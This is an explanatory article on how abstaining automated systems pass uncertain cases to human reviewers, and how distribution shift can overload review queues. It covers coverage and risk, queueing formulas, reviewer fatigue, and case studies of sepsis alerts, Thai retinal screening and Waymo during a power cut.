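# Human reviewer capacity and alert fatigue when automated systems abstain more often

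## How abstaining systems hand cases to people

In selective prediction, an automated system decides only the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to people. An insurer's software may settle most claims itself and send the doubtful ones to a claims handler. A hospital's image classifier may clear the scans that look plainly normal and leave the others to a specialist. The idea is older than modern machine learning, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces it to a 1957 paper by Chow. Researchers also use the terms selective classification, reject option and deferral for much the same thing.

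An automated system abstains when it declines to decide a case and passes it to people, who are its human fallback. Most research on abstention has focused on distinguishing the cases a model will get right from those it will get wrong. But human reviewers, unlike the software, get tired and can examine only so many cases an hour. If the incoming cases change, the share passed to reviewers can rise within hours, long before anyone can hire or train another reviewer.

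### Coverage and selective risk

For each case, the model produces an answer and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A common score, which Heng and Soh (2025) discuss in *Know When to Abstain*, is the probability that a classifier assigns to its most likely answer. For a language model, which writes text instead of choosing from a list, an operator can generate several answers to the same question and count how many agree. The system keeps the model's answer if the score is at or above a threshold, τ, and abstains otherwise.

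Two quantities describe the result. Suppose that N cases arrive, that n(τ) of them score at least τ, and that the system gets e(τ) of those n(τ) wrong. Then

coverage: c(τ) = n(τ) / N

selective risk: r(τ) = e(τ) / n(τ)

Coverage, c(τ), is the share of cases that the system decides by itself at threshold τ, and the abstention rate is 1 − c(τ). Selective risk is the error rate on the decided cases. An operating point is the coverage and selective risk at a given threshold.

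In a hypothetical set of ten claims, the system's confidence scores are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.71, 0.63 and 0.55. Its answers to the claims scored 0.88, 0.71 and 0.55 are wrong, and the other seven are right.

| Threshold τ | Claims decided | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk | Claims passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% | 3 |
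| 0.86 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% | 5 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 6 |

Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) and many other papers use to compare systems. Raising the threshold usually lowers both risk and coverage, but not always. In the table, moving from 0.75 to 0.86 lowers coverage but raises risk, because the two claims that the system stops answering are ones it had right. The shape of the curve depends on how well the scores rank the cases. Heng and Soh show that the best possible ranking orders cases by how probable such a case is among those the classifier gets right, divided by how probable it is among those it gets wrong. Any score that puts the cases in the same order gives the same curve.

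A model's errors can be concentrated in its least confident answers, which are the ones a fallback reviewer would handle. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a model to determine from reports of medical trials whether an outcome rose, fell or did not change significantly. Its error rate was 7.3 percent on all 1,218 test questions and 2.6 percent on the 80 percent of answers with the highest confidence. These figures imply an error rate of about 26 percent on the remaining fifth, ten times the rate on the answers a reader would accept unchecked.

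The cases a system defers can also differ in kind from those it keeps. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports a test on images of the digestive tract in which accuracy rose from 68.3 percent when the system classified every image to 85.2 percent when it classified only a quarter of them. Most of the gain came from recognising normal images. The system found only 61.1 percent of the abnormalities in the images it kept. Most of the remaining detection work was in the three quarters of images that went to experts.

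Operators set the threshold, τ, on a calibration set, a batch of past cases with known answers. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. The first fixes the coverage and accepts the resulting risk. For 96 percent coverage, τ is the score that 4 percent of the calibration cases fall below. The second fixes the highest tolerable risk and maximizes coverage within that limit. In high-stakes uses, operators are more likely to fix the risk, according to *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024). Neither method keeps the number of abstentions steady once live cases stop resembling the calibration set.

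A system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much human work it creates. That work depends on how reliability changes as people review more of the system's cases. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8 percent of the cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5 percent. To reach a combined reliability of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 percent, a difference of 96 reviews per thousand cases.

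*GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes thresholds from explicit abstention, in which developers add "I don't know" to the possible answers and train the model to choose it. An operator can change a threshold without retraining the model, but has to retrain it to change when it answers "I don't know". In learning to defer, developers train the system to pass a case on when a person is at least as likely as the model to get it right. Mou and colleagues give the ideal rule as deferring when P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x), where x is the case, y is the true answer, m is the person's answer, and the maximum is taken over all possible answers. Under this rule, the model keeps even a case it is very unsure of if a person is less likely to get it right.

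### Deferred cases, alerts and approvals

When an automated system abstains, a person gets the case to decide. Two other jobs look similar, and researchers often study all three as human oversight. One is responding to an alert that something may be wrong, such as a drug allergy warning when a doctor enters a prescription. The other is approving a proposal, as when a programmer reads code written by an AI agent and accepts or rejects it.

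The jobs differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a human role a gate if the process cannot produce a result without it, and a switch if the process runs by default and the person can only step in. A person who reviews a deferred claim or a proposal that needs a signature is a gate. A person who receives an alert is often only a switch, since the process continues if nobody reacts. Unlike a deferred case in its pure form, a proposal comes with an answer, which the reviewer can accept in a second.

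Much of the evidence on fatigue concerns alerts and approvals. In hospitals, clinicians override some kinds of medication alert more than 90 percent of the time, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians override true alerts too. These rates are a weak measure of inattention because, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out, an override may be a sound response to a duplicate message or a known exception. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* adds that researchers have mostly inferred fatigue from overrides and response times, assuming that tired clinicians dismiss alerts unread.

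The evidence on approvals is newer and comes largely from software development, where AI agents stop to ask permission before they act. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term "approval fatigue" for users who no longer look closely at what they approve. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when time was short. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rates for agent-written code rose over time by 9.1 percentage points for Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, and by 3.8 points for another agent, Devin. The rates for two other agents, which had few repeat reviewers, changed by 2 points or less. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for three of the four, which suggests a change in the reviewers more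 than in any one agent's code. However, all the agents may have improved over the same months, which would produce the same pattern.

Whether any of this applies to deferred cases depends on how the review is set up. Someone can dismiss an alert or approve a proposal without examining it, and the result still looks like a decision. A reviewer with a deferred claim has to supply the answer, so they can skip the examination only if something in the workflow makes that possible. The screen may show the machine's low-confidence answer next to a button that confirms it, which effectively turns the job into approval. Or nearly all deferred claims may be payable, so that a reviewer can press "pay" without reading them and seldom be wrong.

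Reviewers' alertness also depends on how often they find errors. Clinicians learn to ignore alerts that are mostly irrelevant, but a well-ranked set of deferred cases contains many that the machine would have got wrong, about one in four in Li's test. This gives reviewers more reason to stay alert than a doctor who sees dozens of allergy warnings a day. The advantage shrinks if the threshold is so cautious that easy cases fill the queue.

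Findings on ordinary tiredness apply more directly, because researchers have measured it in people who were deciding cases themselves. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.74 percent in the early morning and 71.70 percent in the late morning. They also examined the records of people who had labelled simple photographs and found nine who passed the attention checks but lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. Because these nine were selected for their decline, they show that accuracy can fall even on easy material but give little indication of how common this is.

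### What most coverage-risk curves assume about the reviewer

Nothing in the formula for selective risk refers to the people who receive the other cases. To judge the whole arrangement one needs a further term. If reviewers decide a deferred case correctly with probability q, the share of all cases that end correctly is, in the form Chatrath and colleagues give it,

R = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)q

For the ten claims with the threshold at 0.75, R is 0.6 + 0.3q. If the reviewer is right 90 percent of the time (q = 0.9), R is 87 percent, compared with 70 percent for the machine alone. At q = 0.6, R is 78 percent. At q = 1/3, review does not raise R, because the machine would also have got one of the three deferred claims right.

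Li encountered this limit when using a larger AI model instead of a human reviewer. For a related version of the trial-reading model, sending the least confident answers to the larger model lowered the estimated combined accuracy at every deferral rate tested. Li released the final model with deferral turned off.

Most published curves rest on the assumption, often unstated, that the reviewer is always available, always equally accurate and costs the same for every case. Chow's classical formulation, as restated by Liang and colleagues, sets a fixed cost ε for each rejection, whether one case is waiting or a thousand. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues object that existing deferral methods treat experts as "static oracles with constant performance". *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*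 (2026) lists among its limitations that its model leaves out changes in expert behaviour and limits on availability. Chatrath and colleagues address the issue more openly, warning that q may change with the threshold because a stricter selection can leave reviewers with harder cases. They also calculate the lowest q at which a system would still meet its target.

Papers that relax one part of the assumption tend to keep another. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) increases the penalty for deferring a case as more cases are waiting, but assumes that experts always give the correct answer. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) caps the share of deferred cases to reflect limited human effort. This fixed percentage does not account for how many cases arrive in a given hour.

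Researchers often estimate the accuracy of a human-machine team by collecting people's answers without any AI present and using them wherever the machine would have abstained. This assumes that people decide a deferred case just as they would decide any other. The assumption failed in two experiments. Bondi and colleagues tested it with volunteers looking for animals in wildlife photographs, and Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested it with 259 clinicians.

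### A claims-screening system

A hypothetical insurer uses an automated system to screen claims, and five reviewers decide the claims on which it abstains.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Claims arriving | 1,000 an hour |
| Abstention rate | 4% (coverage 96%) |
| Claims passed to reviewers | 40 an hour |
| Review capacity | 5 reviewers × 10 claims = 50 an hour |
| Cost of a wrong decision | 100 units |
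| Cost of a review | 5 units |

The system decides 960 claims an hour by itself, so each percentage point of selective risk means 9.6 wrong decisions, which cost 960 units. The 40 reviews cost 200 units, as much as two wrong decisions. The usual assumption is that each review costs 5 units however many claims arrive, and that the fortieth claim of the hour gets the same care as the first.

Each review takes six minutes, so the five reviewers can complete 50 an hour. Utilisation, the rate at which review work arrives divided by the rate at which the reviewers can complete it, is 40/50, or 0.8. The team could take on ten more claims an hour, which is 1 percent of the 1,000 that arrive, so an abstention rate of 5 percent would use all of its capacity.

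## Why abstentions rise when the data change

The insurer's threshold passes on 4 percent of claims because 4 percent of the claims in the calibration set scored below it. The abstention rate also depends on the scores of incoming claims. Distribution shift is a change in incoming cases relative to the data developers used to build the system and set its threshold. Liang and colleagues adapt the definitions of coverage and selective risk to distribution shift by averaging over the new cases instead of the old ones. Coverage and selective risk can therefore change even when the model and the threshold stay the same.

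### How a small fall in confidence doubles the number of reviews

Suppose that the confidence scores follow a normal distribution. The 4th percentile lies 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, so the insurer puts the threshold there. Then the incoming claims become a little less familiar and the mean score falls by 0.35 standard deviations. The threshold is now only 1.40 standard deviations below the mean, and about 8 percent of scores fall short of it. If the mean falls by d standard deviations,

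abstention rate = Φ(−1.75 + d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations from its mean.

| Fall in mean score (standard deviations) | Abstention rate | Claims passed on per hour, to the nearest ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 40 |
| 0.11 | 5% | 50 |
| 0.20 | 6% | 60 |
| 0.35 | 8% | 80 |
| 0.50 | 11% | 110 |
| 1.00 | 23% | 230 |

A fall of 0.11 standard deviations is enough to use all of the team's capacity. A fall of 0.35 sends 80 claims an hour to reviewers who can complete 50. On a coverage chart, this larger fall appears as a dip from 96 to 92 percent, which a manager could easily overlook.

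Abstentions rise proportionally more in systems that rarely abstain. The same fall of 0.35 standard deviations raises an abstention rate of 20 percent to 31 percent, which is about one and a half times as much work. It raises a rate of 1 percent to 2.4 percent, which is more than twice as much. A small review team behind a highly automated system therefore faces a larger relative increase in work than a large team behind a cautious one.

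Abstentions can rise even if the average score does not fall. If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation grows by a quarter, the threshold is again 1.40 of the new standard deviations below the mean, and the abstention rate is again 8 percent. This could happen if some claims became easier while others became harder. An operator who watched only the average confidence would not detect this change.

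Real scores rarely follow a normal distribution. Scores between 0 and 1 often cluster near 1, and exactly how much abstentions rise depends on how many cases score just above the threshold.

### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

The number of cases that reach people is the number of arrivals multiplied by the share that crosses the threshold, and these two can move in opposite directions. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers counted alerts about patients with high scores rather than abstentions, but the number of either depends on a fixed cut-off. They used a threshold of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

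Between three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case, the number of patients fell by 35 percent, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations. Alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363 a day, and the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent. In the eight weeks before the first case, alerts had stayed between 863 and 983 a day. They were still at 911 one week after it and reached 1,504 by the fifth week.

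Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share to the cancelled operations and to the sicker patients who remained. The cancellations can explain only part of the increase. Even if all 953 original alerts had come from patients who would have been in hospital anyway, the share among 6,634 patients would have been 14 percent. The rest must come from sicker patients or from the model's response to a disease that was new to it.

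The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it cannot show how many of the extra alerts were false. Many may have been justified, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. The load on nurses was the same whether or not the alerts were justified. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses had reported that there were too many.

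### Harder cases, needless abstentions and confident errors

A shift in the data can affect an abstaining system in three ways. The table gives hypothetical figures for the claims system. In an ordinary hour, 1 percent of the system's own decisions are wrong, and it would have been wrong on a quarter of the claims it deferred.

| | Claims passed on per hour | Of these, claims the system would have got wrong | Wrong decisions by the system per hour |
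|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder cases | 80 | 20 | 9 |
| Needless abstentions | 80 | 10 | 9 |
| Confident errors | 40 | 10 | 48 |

When the claims really are harder, the system is meant to abstain more often. It would make more mistakes if it decided them all itself, so it sends the risky ones to reviewers. The reviewers have twice the work, but each review prevents as many errors on average as before.

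Abstentions can also rise even when the model would still be right. A new claim form or a different camera may make cases look unfamiliar without making them harder. Some operators add a detector that rejects anything unlike the training data, and Liang and colleagues point out that such detectors also reject cases the model classifies correctly. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) describes an extreme version of this problem in the theory of learning under shift, where some earlier algorithms could reject an entire batch of new data after a tiny change.

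Another approach limits the abstention rate on the new data to ε + d, where ε is the rate allowed on the old data and d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of cases. Goel and colleagues found efficient algorithms of this kind for some simple models, such as small decision trees, under standard assumptions about the training data. Even this proportionate increase in abstentions can be more than a small team can review. If ε is 4 percent and a new type of claim makes up 5 percent of arrivals, the limit is 9 percent, or 90 claims an hour.

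Confident errors are the most dangerous of the three, because the scores stay high while the answers get worse. One cause is a case whose correct answer is missing from the model's list of options. Any answer the model gives is then wrong, as Liang and colleagues note, and its score will not necessarily be low. In the table, the share of wrong decisions rises from 1 to 5 percent, which raises the insurer's cost from 960 to about 4,800 units an hour. The reviewers still receive 40 claims and have time for ten more. They could correct many of the errors, but the system sends them only claims that score below the threshold. Hiring more reviewers would not help, and a manager who judged the system by the length of the queue would not notice the problem.

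The abstention rate can be used to detect changes in the data. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) describes a method that calculates limits within which coverage, the share of cases the system answers, should almost always stay if the data have not changed. The method then checks recent batches of cases against these limits at several thresholds. In tests on image classifiers, with changes ranging from simple noise to deliberately misleading images, it was generally better at detecting shifts than the alternatives. It doesn't need the correct answers, so it takes little effort to run.

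For the same reason, the test cannot distinguish harder cases from needless abstentions, and it misses confident errors if the distribution of scores stays the same. Bar-Shalom and colleagues mention a similar test based on selective risk, but it requires correct answers. The reviewers' decisions provide some of these for the claims the system defers. If the operator also records the answer the system would have given on each deferred claim, a rising rate of agreement with the reviewers suggests needless abstention. For the claims the system decides itself, someone has to check a sample.

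### Rejected eye scans in Thailand

In Thai clinics, Google tested a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. The system was more than 90 percent accurate. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a set quality, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

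The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they believed a rejected scan showed no disease and the follow-up appointment was unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted. Slow internet connections added to the delays, and Engadget reports that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds.

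The specialists were the human fallback, and Thailand had only about 200 of them for some 4.5 million patients with diabetes. The health ministry wanted to screen 60 percent of these patients every year. If one in five screened patients had needed a specialist because of a rejected image, each specialist would have received 2,700 such patients a year, in addition to those in whom the system had found disease.

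Some of the rejections were harder cases and some were probably needless. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that blurs or dark areas can hide features needed for a diagnosis, but that clinicians differ in which images they consider readable. During the study, the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images together with the patient's medical records, instead of the clinic referring these patients automatically. Beede reports that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. The change did not affect the rejection rate, but it made each rejection less of a burden for the patient and required a specialist's time.

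### Why the extra cases arrive together

If each of the 1,000 claims an hour had an independent 4 percent chance of falling below the threshold, the number passed on would vary with a standard deviation of about 6. Most hours would bring between 28 and 52 claims, and an hour with 80 would practically never happen by chance. When 80 do arrive, the increase nearly always has a common cause, such as a storm, a new form or a broken scanner, that affects many claims at once until it passes or someone fixes it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, for example, many of Waymo's driverless cars sent requests for human help at about the same time.

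A common cause can also affect only some sites. In a study at Temple University in Philadelphia, retinal photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics, according to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*. A reviewer who covered the primary care sites would face far more rejected images than the programme average.

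Because the extra cases share a cause, they tend to resemble one another. A reviewer who has worked out how to handle one storm claim may handle the next more quickly, but a misunderstanding can cause errors across the whole group, rather than in the one or two cases it would affect in a mixed queue. Review procedures may also fit the new cases badly. Wong and colleagues warn that hospitals built many of their sepsis workflows around bacterial infections, so even an accurate alert might have led staff to respond unsuitably to a patient with COVID-19.

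The number of claims therefore measures only part of the reviewers' workload. The insurer's five reviewers have a combined 300 minutes of review time per hour, and 40 ordinary claims at six minutes each take 240. The table shows the effect of adding 40 unfamiliar claims.

| Time per unfamiliar claim | Total work arriving per hour | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 360 minutes | 1.2 |
| 6 minutes | 480 minutes | 1.6 |
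| 9 minutes | 600 minutes | 2.0 |

The number of claims is 80 in every row. If the unfamiliar claims take nine minutes each, the average review lasts seven and a half minutes and the team can complete 40 an hour, fewer than before the shift. The reviewers' accuracy, q, may also fall, because the new claims are as unfamiliar to them as they are to the system.

### When no threshold can be certified

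An operator who notices a shift may want to know whether any threshold still keeps the error rate within its limit. Liu, Qiao and colleagues study this question in *Certify or Refuse* (2026) under covariate shift, where the mix of cases changes but the right answer to each case does not. The operator sets the highest acceptable selective risk, the lowest acceptable coverage, and how sure it wants to be of meeting both.

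The procedure uses old cases with known answers and new cases without them. It estimates how much more or less common each kind of case has become and reweights the old cases to match. For each threshold on a preset list, it then calculates a cautiously high estimate of the selective risk and a cautiously low estimate of the coverage. If any thresholds pass both tests, it certifies the one with the highest estimated coverage. Otherwise it certifies none.

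A refusal leaves the operator without a threshold it can trust. One option is to pass every case to people, which Liu and colleagues call "a no-automatic-answer guarantee, not a success". The system then makes no errors of its own because it makes no decisions. The insurer would have to send all 1,000 claims an hour to a team that can complete 50.

Liu and colleagues tried the procedure on two language models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They calibrated it on SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia passages, and then applied it to NewsQA, which has questions about news articles. The models had to answer at least 60 percent of the new questions, with at most 10 percent of those answers wrong. The procedure refused in all 2,000 runs, and a later check against the correct answers supported the refusals. Within the 10 percent limit, Llama could have answered an estimated 5 percent of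 the questions and DeepSeek 21 percent, leaving people to answer the other 95 or 79 percent.

A simpler rule, which treated its estimates as exact, almost always found a threshold for Llama that appeared to meet the target. But on average, 27.8 percent of the answers it let through were wrong, nearly three times the permitted rate. If an operator had relied on this rule, reviewers would have seen none of these confident errors.

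The procedure also certifies no threshold when a suitable one exists but there are too few data to prove it. Across 1,024 simulated settings, a version given the exact change in the data certified thresholds in 583, while a version that had to estimate the change, as any real operator would, certified them in 8. Neither certified a threshold that broke the limits. In one setting examined in detail, the version that estimated the change needed 64 times as much data to certify a threshold every time.

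The more automation an operator demands, the more labelled cases it needs. The number grows roughly as 1/s², where s is the gap between the highest coverage possible within the risk limit and the coverage the operator demands. Halving the gap quadruples the number of cases, so an operator that demands nearly all the automation the model could safely provide is the most likely to get a refusal.

Separate guarantees for separate groups make this harder still. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines whether a limited calibration set can support a certificate for each group an operator wants to report on when the data have not shifted. To be 95 percent sure that an error rate is below 1 percent, one needs about 300 checked cases with no errors. An insurer with 20 regions would need about 6,000 to be this sure of each region separately, and more to be 95 percent sure of all 20 at once. If one region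 with a twentieth of the claims had no certificate and the insurer sent all of that region's claims to reviewers, reviews would rise from 40 to 88 an hour, even if the claims had not changed.

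## How the review queue saturates

A deferred claim has to wait when all the reviewers are busy with earlier ones. How long it waits depends on λ, the number of claims passed on per hour, μ, the number one reviewer can complete per hour, and k, the number of reviewers. Together they give the utilisation:

ρ = λ / (kμ)

For the insurer, ρ is 0.8, as before. The reviewers are free a fifth of the time, but claims still queue because they arrive unevenly. Eight may come within five minutes and none in the next ten.

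### Waits when the team can keep up

The Erlang C formula gives the average time a claim waits for a reviewer. It assumes that claims arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (most are short and a few are long), and that whoever is free takes the next claim from one shared queue.

Let a = λ/μ be the workload measured in reviewers. The insurer's 40 claims an hour would keep four people busy without a pause, so a = 4. The chance that a new claim finds everyone busy is

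P(wait) = B / (S + B)

where B = (aᵏ / k!) / (1 − ρ) and S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!

The average wait, counting claims that do not wait at all, is

mean wait = P(wait) / (kμ − λ)

The denominator, kμ − λ, is the team's spare capacity. With a = 4 and k = 5, B is 42.7 and S is 34.3, so 55 percent of claims have to wait. Spare capacity is 10 claims an hour, so the average wait across all claims is 0.55/10 of an hour, or 3.3 minutes.

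| Claims passed on per hour | Utilisation | Claims that wait | Mean wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.60 | 24% | 0.7 minutes | 0.4 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 55% | 3.3 minutes | 2 |
| 45 | 0.90 | 76% | 9 minutes | 7 |
| 48 | 0.96 | 90% | 27 minutes | 22 |
| 49 | 0.98 | 95% | 57 minutes | 47 |

When the abstention rate rises from 4 to 4.8 percent, the review load grows from 40 claims an hour to 48. This is only 20 percent more work, but the wait becomes eight times as long, mainly because spare capacity falls from ten claims an hour to two.

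These are long-run averages. At 48 claims an hour, a queue that starts empty takes tens of working hours to settle near the 27-minute average. A single morning at that rate may therefore cause almost no noticeable delay, but if the rate continues, delays are long by the end of the week.

### When claims arrive faster than reviewers can finish them

At a utilisation of 1 or more, the queue is saturated. There is no long-run average wait, and Erlang C no longer applies. The backlog after t hours is roughly

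backlog = (λ − kμ) × t

If 80 claims arrive an hour and reviewers can handle only 50, the queue grows by 30 claims an hour and reaches 240 after eight hours. If the reviewers take claims in order of arrival, a claim that joins the queue then waits 4.8 hours.

Suppose that the cause then disappears and arrivals return to 40 an hour. The team has only its usual spare capacity of ten claims an hour to work through the backlog, so clearing 240 claims takes 24 hours of staffed time. For a team that works eight hours a day, one bad day means three days of recovery. In general,

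recovery time = length of surge × (λ during surge − kμ) / (kμ − λ afterwards)

The total delay across all claims is about 3,840 claim-hours, and three quarters of it builds up after the abstention rate returns to normal. A manager who watches only the abstention rate would think the incident was over before most of the delay had occurred.

Recovery also depends heavily on how busy the team normally is. If the insurer usually received 45 claims an hour, the same backlog would take 48 hours to clear. A sixth reviewer who joined after the surge would cut recovery from 24 hours to 12. Had this reviewer been there from the start, the backlog would have peaked at 160 and taken 8 hours to clear.

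### Uneven review times and bunched arrivals

Two teams with the same utilisation can have very different waits. For a single reviewer, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula separates the causes. In the form that Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use for human review of AI output, it is

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + Vₛ)/2 × mean review time

where Vₛ is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. Vₛ is 0 if every review takes equally long and 1 for the exponential distribution.

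A reviewer who receives eight claims an hour in a private queue and takes an average of six minutes to review each one has a utilisation of 0.8. The mean wait is 12 minutes if every review takes exactly six minutes, 24 minutes if Vₛ is 1, and 48 minutes if Vₛ is 3. Long reviews increase the mean wait disproportionately because more claims arrive during them.

The mean wait falls from 24 minutes to 3.3 minutes when five reviewers share one queue, with the same workload per reviewer and the same spread of review times. If the insurer gave each reviewer a separate region, one might sit idle while another's claims piled up.

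Bartolucci and Vivo studied what happens when an AI tool drafts the work and a person checks it. Most tasks become quicker, but some errors escape the check and take a long time to correct later. The average time per task can then fall while the wait rises, an effect they call the "variance wedge". Suppose the reviewer above used to spend exactly six minutes on every claim. With a drafting tool, nine claims in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 32, including later corrections. The average falls to five minutes and utilisation to 0.67, but the mean wait rises from 12 minutes to 21.

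An insurer that gave its reviewers such a tool to clear a backlog could therefore be disappointed. Bartolucci and Vivo find that AI drafts help an already overloaded team only if checking and correcting a draft takes less human time, on average, than doing the task by hand, and only if enough of the tasks go through the tool.

Bunched arrivals have a similar effect. Kingman's formula, an approximation that works best at high utilisation, replaces (1 + Vₛ)/2 with (Vₐ + Vₛ)/2, where Vₐ measures variation in the gaps between arrivals the same way Vₛ measures variation in review times. Vₐ is 1 when claims arrive independently at a steady rate. For a team, a common approximation is to multiply the Erlang C wait by the same factor. If the same total number of claims came in clusters, raising Vₐ to 5 while Vₛ was 1, the factor would be 3. The insurer's mean wait would then be about 10 minutes at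 40 claims an hour and about 80 minutes at 48.

### How many reviewers a surge requires

A team needs enough people to do the average amount of work, plus a margin for random variation. Because random variation grows more slowly than the workload, the margin can be proportional to the square root of the workload:

k ≈ a + β√a

The operator sets β higher to get shorter waits, and 1 is a common starting point. Eighty claims an hour is enough work to keep eight reviewers fully busy. The square root of 8 is about 2.8, so with β at 1 the rule gives 8 + 2.8, or about 11 reviewers.

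| Reviewers | Utilisation at 80 claims an hour | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | no long-run average |
| 9 | 0.89 | 3.9 minutes |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.2 minutes |
| 11 | 0.73 | 0.5 minutes |

With nine reviewers, the insurer's customers would wait nearly the same time as in an ordinary hour. Having 11 would save three minutes, but the main reason for the larger team is that the forecast could be wrong. If average confidence fell by 0.5 standard deviations instead of 0.35, 110 claims an hour would arrive, which would keep all 11 reviewers constantly busy and be more than nine could handle.

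The square-root rule covers random variation around a known average, but the average is unknown during a distribution shift, and large teams are especially exposed to this problem. With β = 1, the rule assigns 6 people to 4 reviewers' worth of work, and that team saturates when the work rises by 50 percent. It assigns 420 people to 400 reviewers' worth, and that team saturates when the work rises by 5 percent. The large team is more efficient in ordinary times because independent fluctuations cancel out, but it has little spare capacity for increases that share a common cause and so don't cancel out.

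### Assumptions that fail during a shift

Erlang C assumes that claims arrive independently and at a steady rate. Both assumptions fail when many claims arrive from a common cause. It also assumes that review times stay the same. If the 40 extra claims an hour take nine minutes each, which cuts the team's capacity to 40 an hour, the backlog after eight hours is 320 instead of 240. Recovery then takes 40 hours instead of 24, because the backlog is larger and its claims take longer to review.

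The formulas also assume that each case arrives once and creates no extra work while it waits. In practice, customers call to ask about their claims, and hurried decisions come back as appeals. If one in ten reviewed claims returned for another review, 40 new claims an hour would become 44 reviews, and the mean wait would rise from 3.3 minutes to about 8. Another assumption is that reviewers work at the same speed and accuracy however long the queue is, but people's speed and accuracy change with the queue.

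Most of these errors make the formulas too optimistic, but some cases stop needing an answer before a reviewer reaches them. A customer may withdraw a claim, or a driverless car may find its own way past an obstacle. When these requests leave the queue, it stays shorter than the formulas predict. They can waste reviewers' time if the system does not remove them.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

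On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had 829 vehicles operating in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that in some cases the vehicle sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then waits for the answer. Each request is an abstention, and the remote workers are the human fallback.

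The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but the outage also produced a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation and a backlog. In its filing, Waymo said its vehicles had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some vehicles waited at intersections for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m., began parking or recalling the vehicles, and resumed service in most areas the next day.

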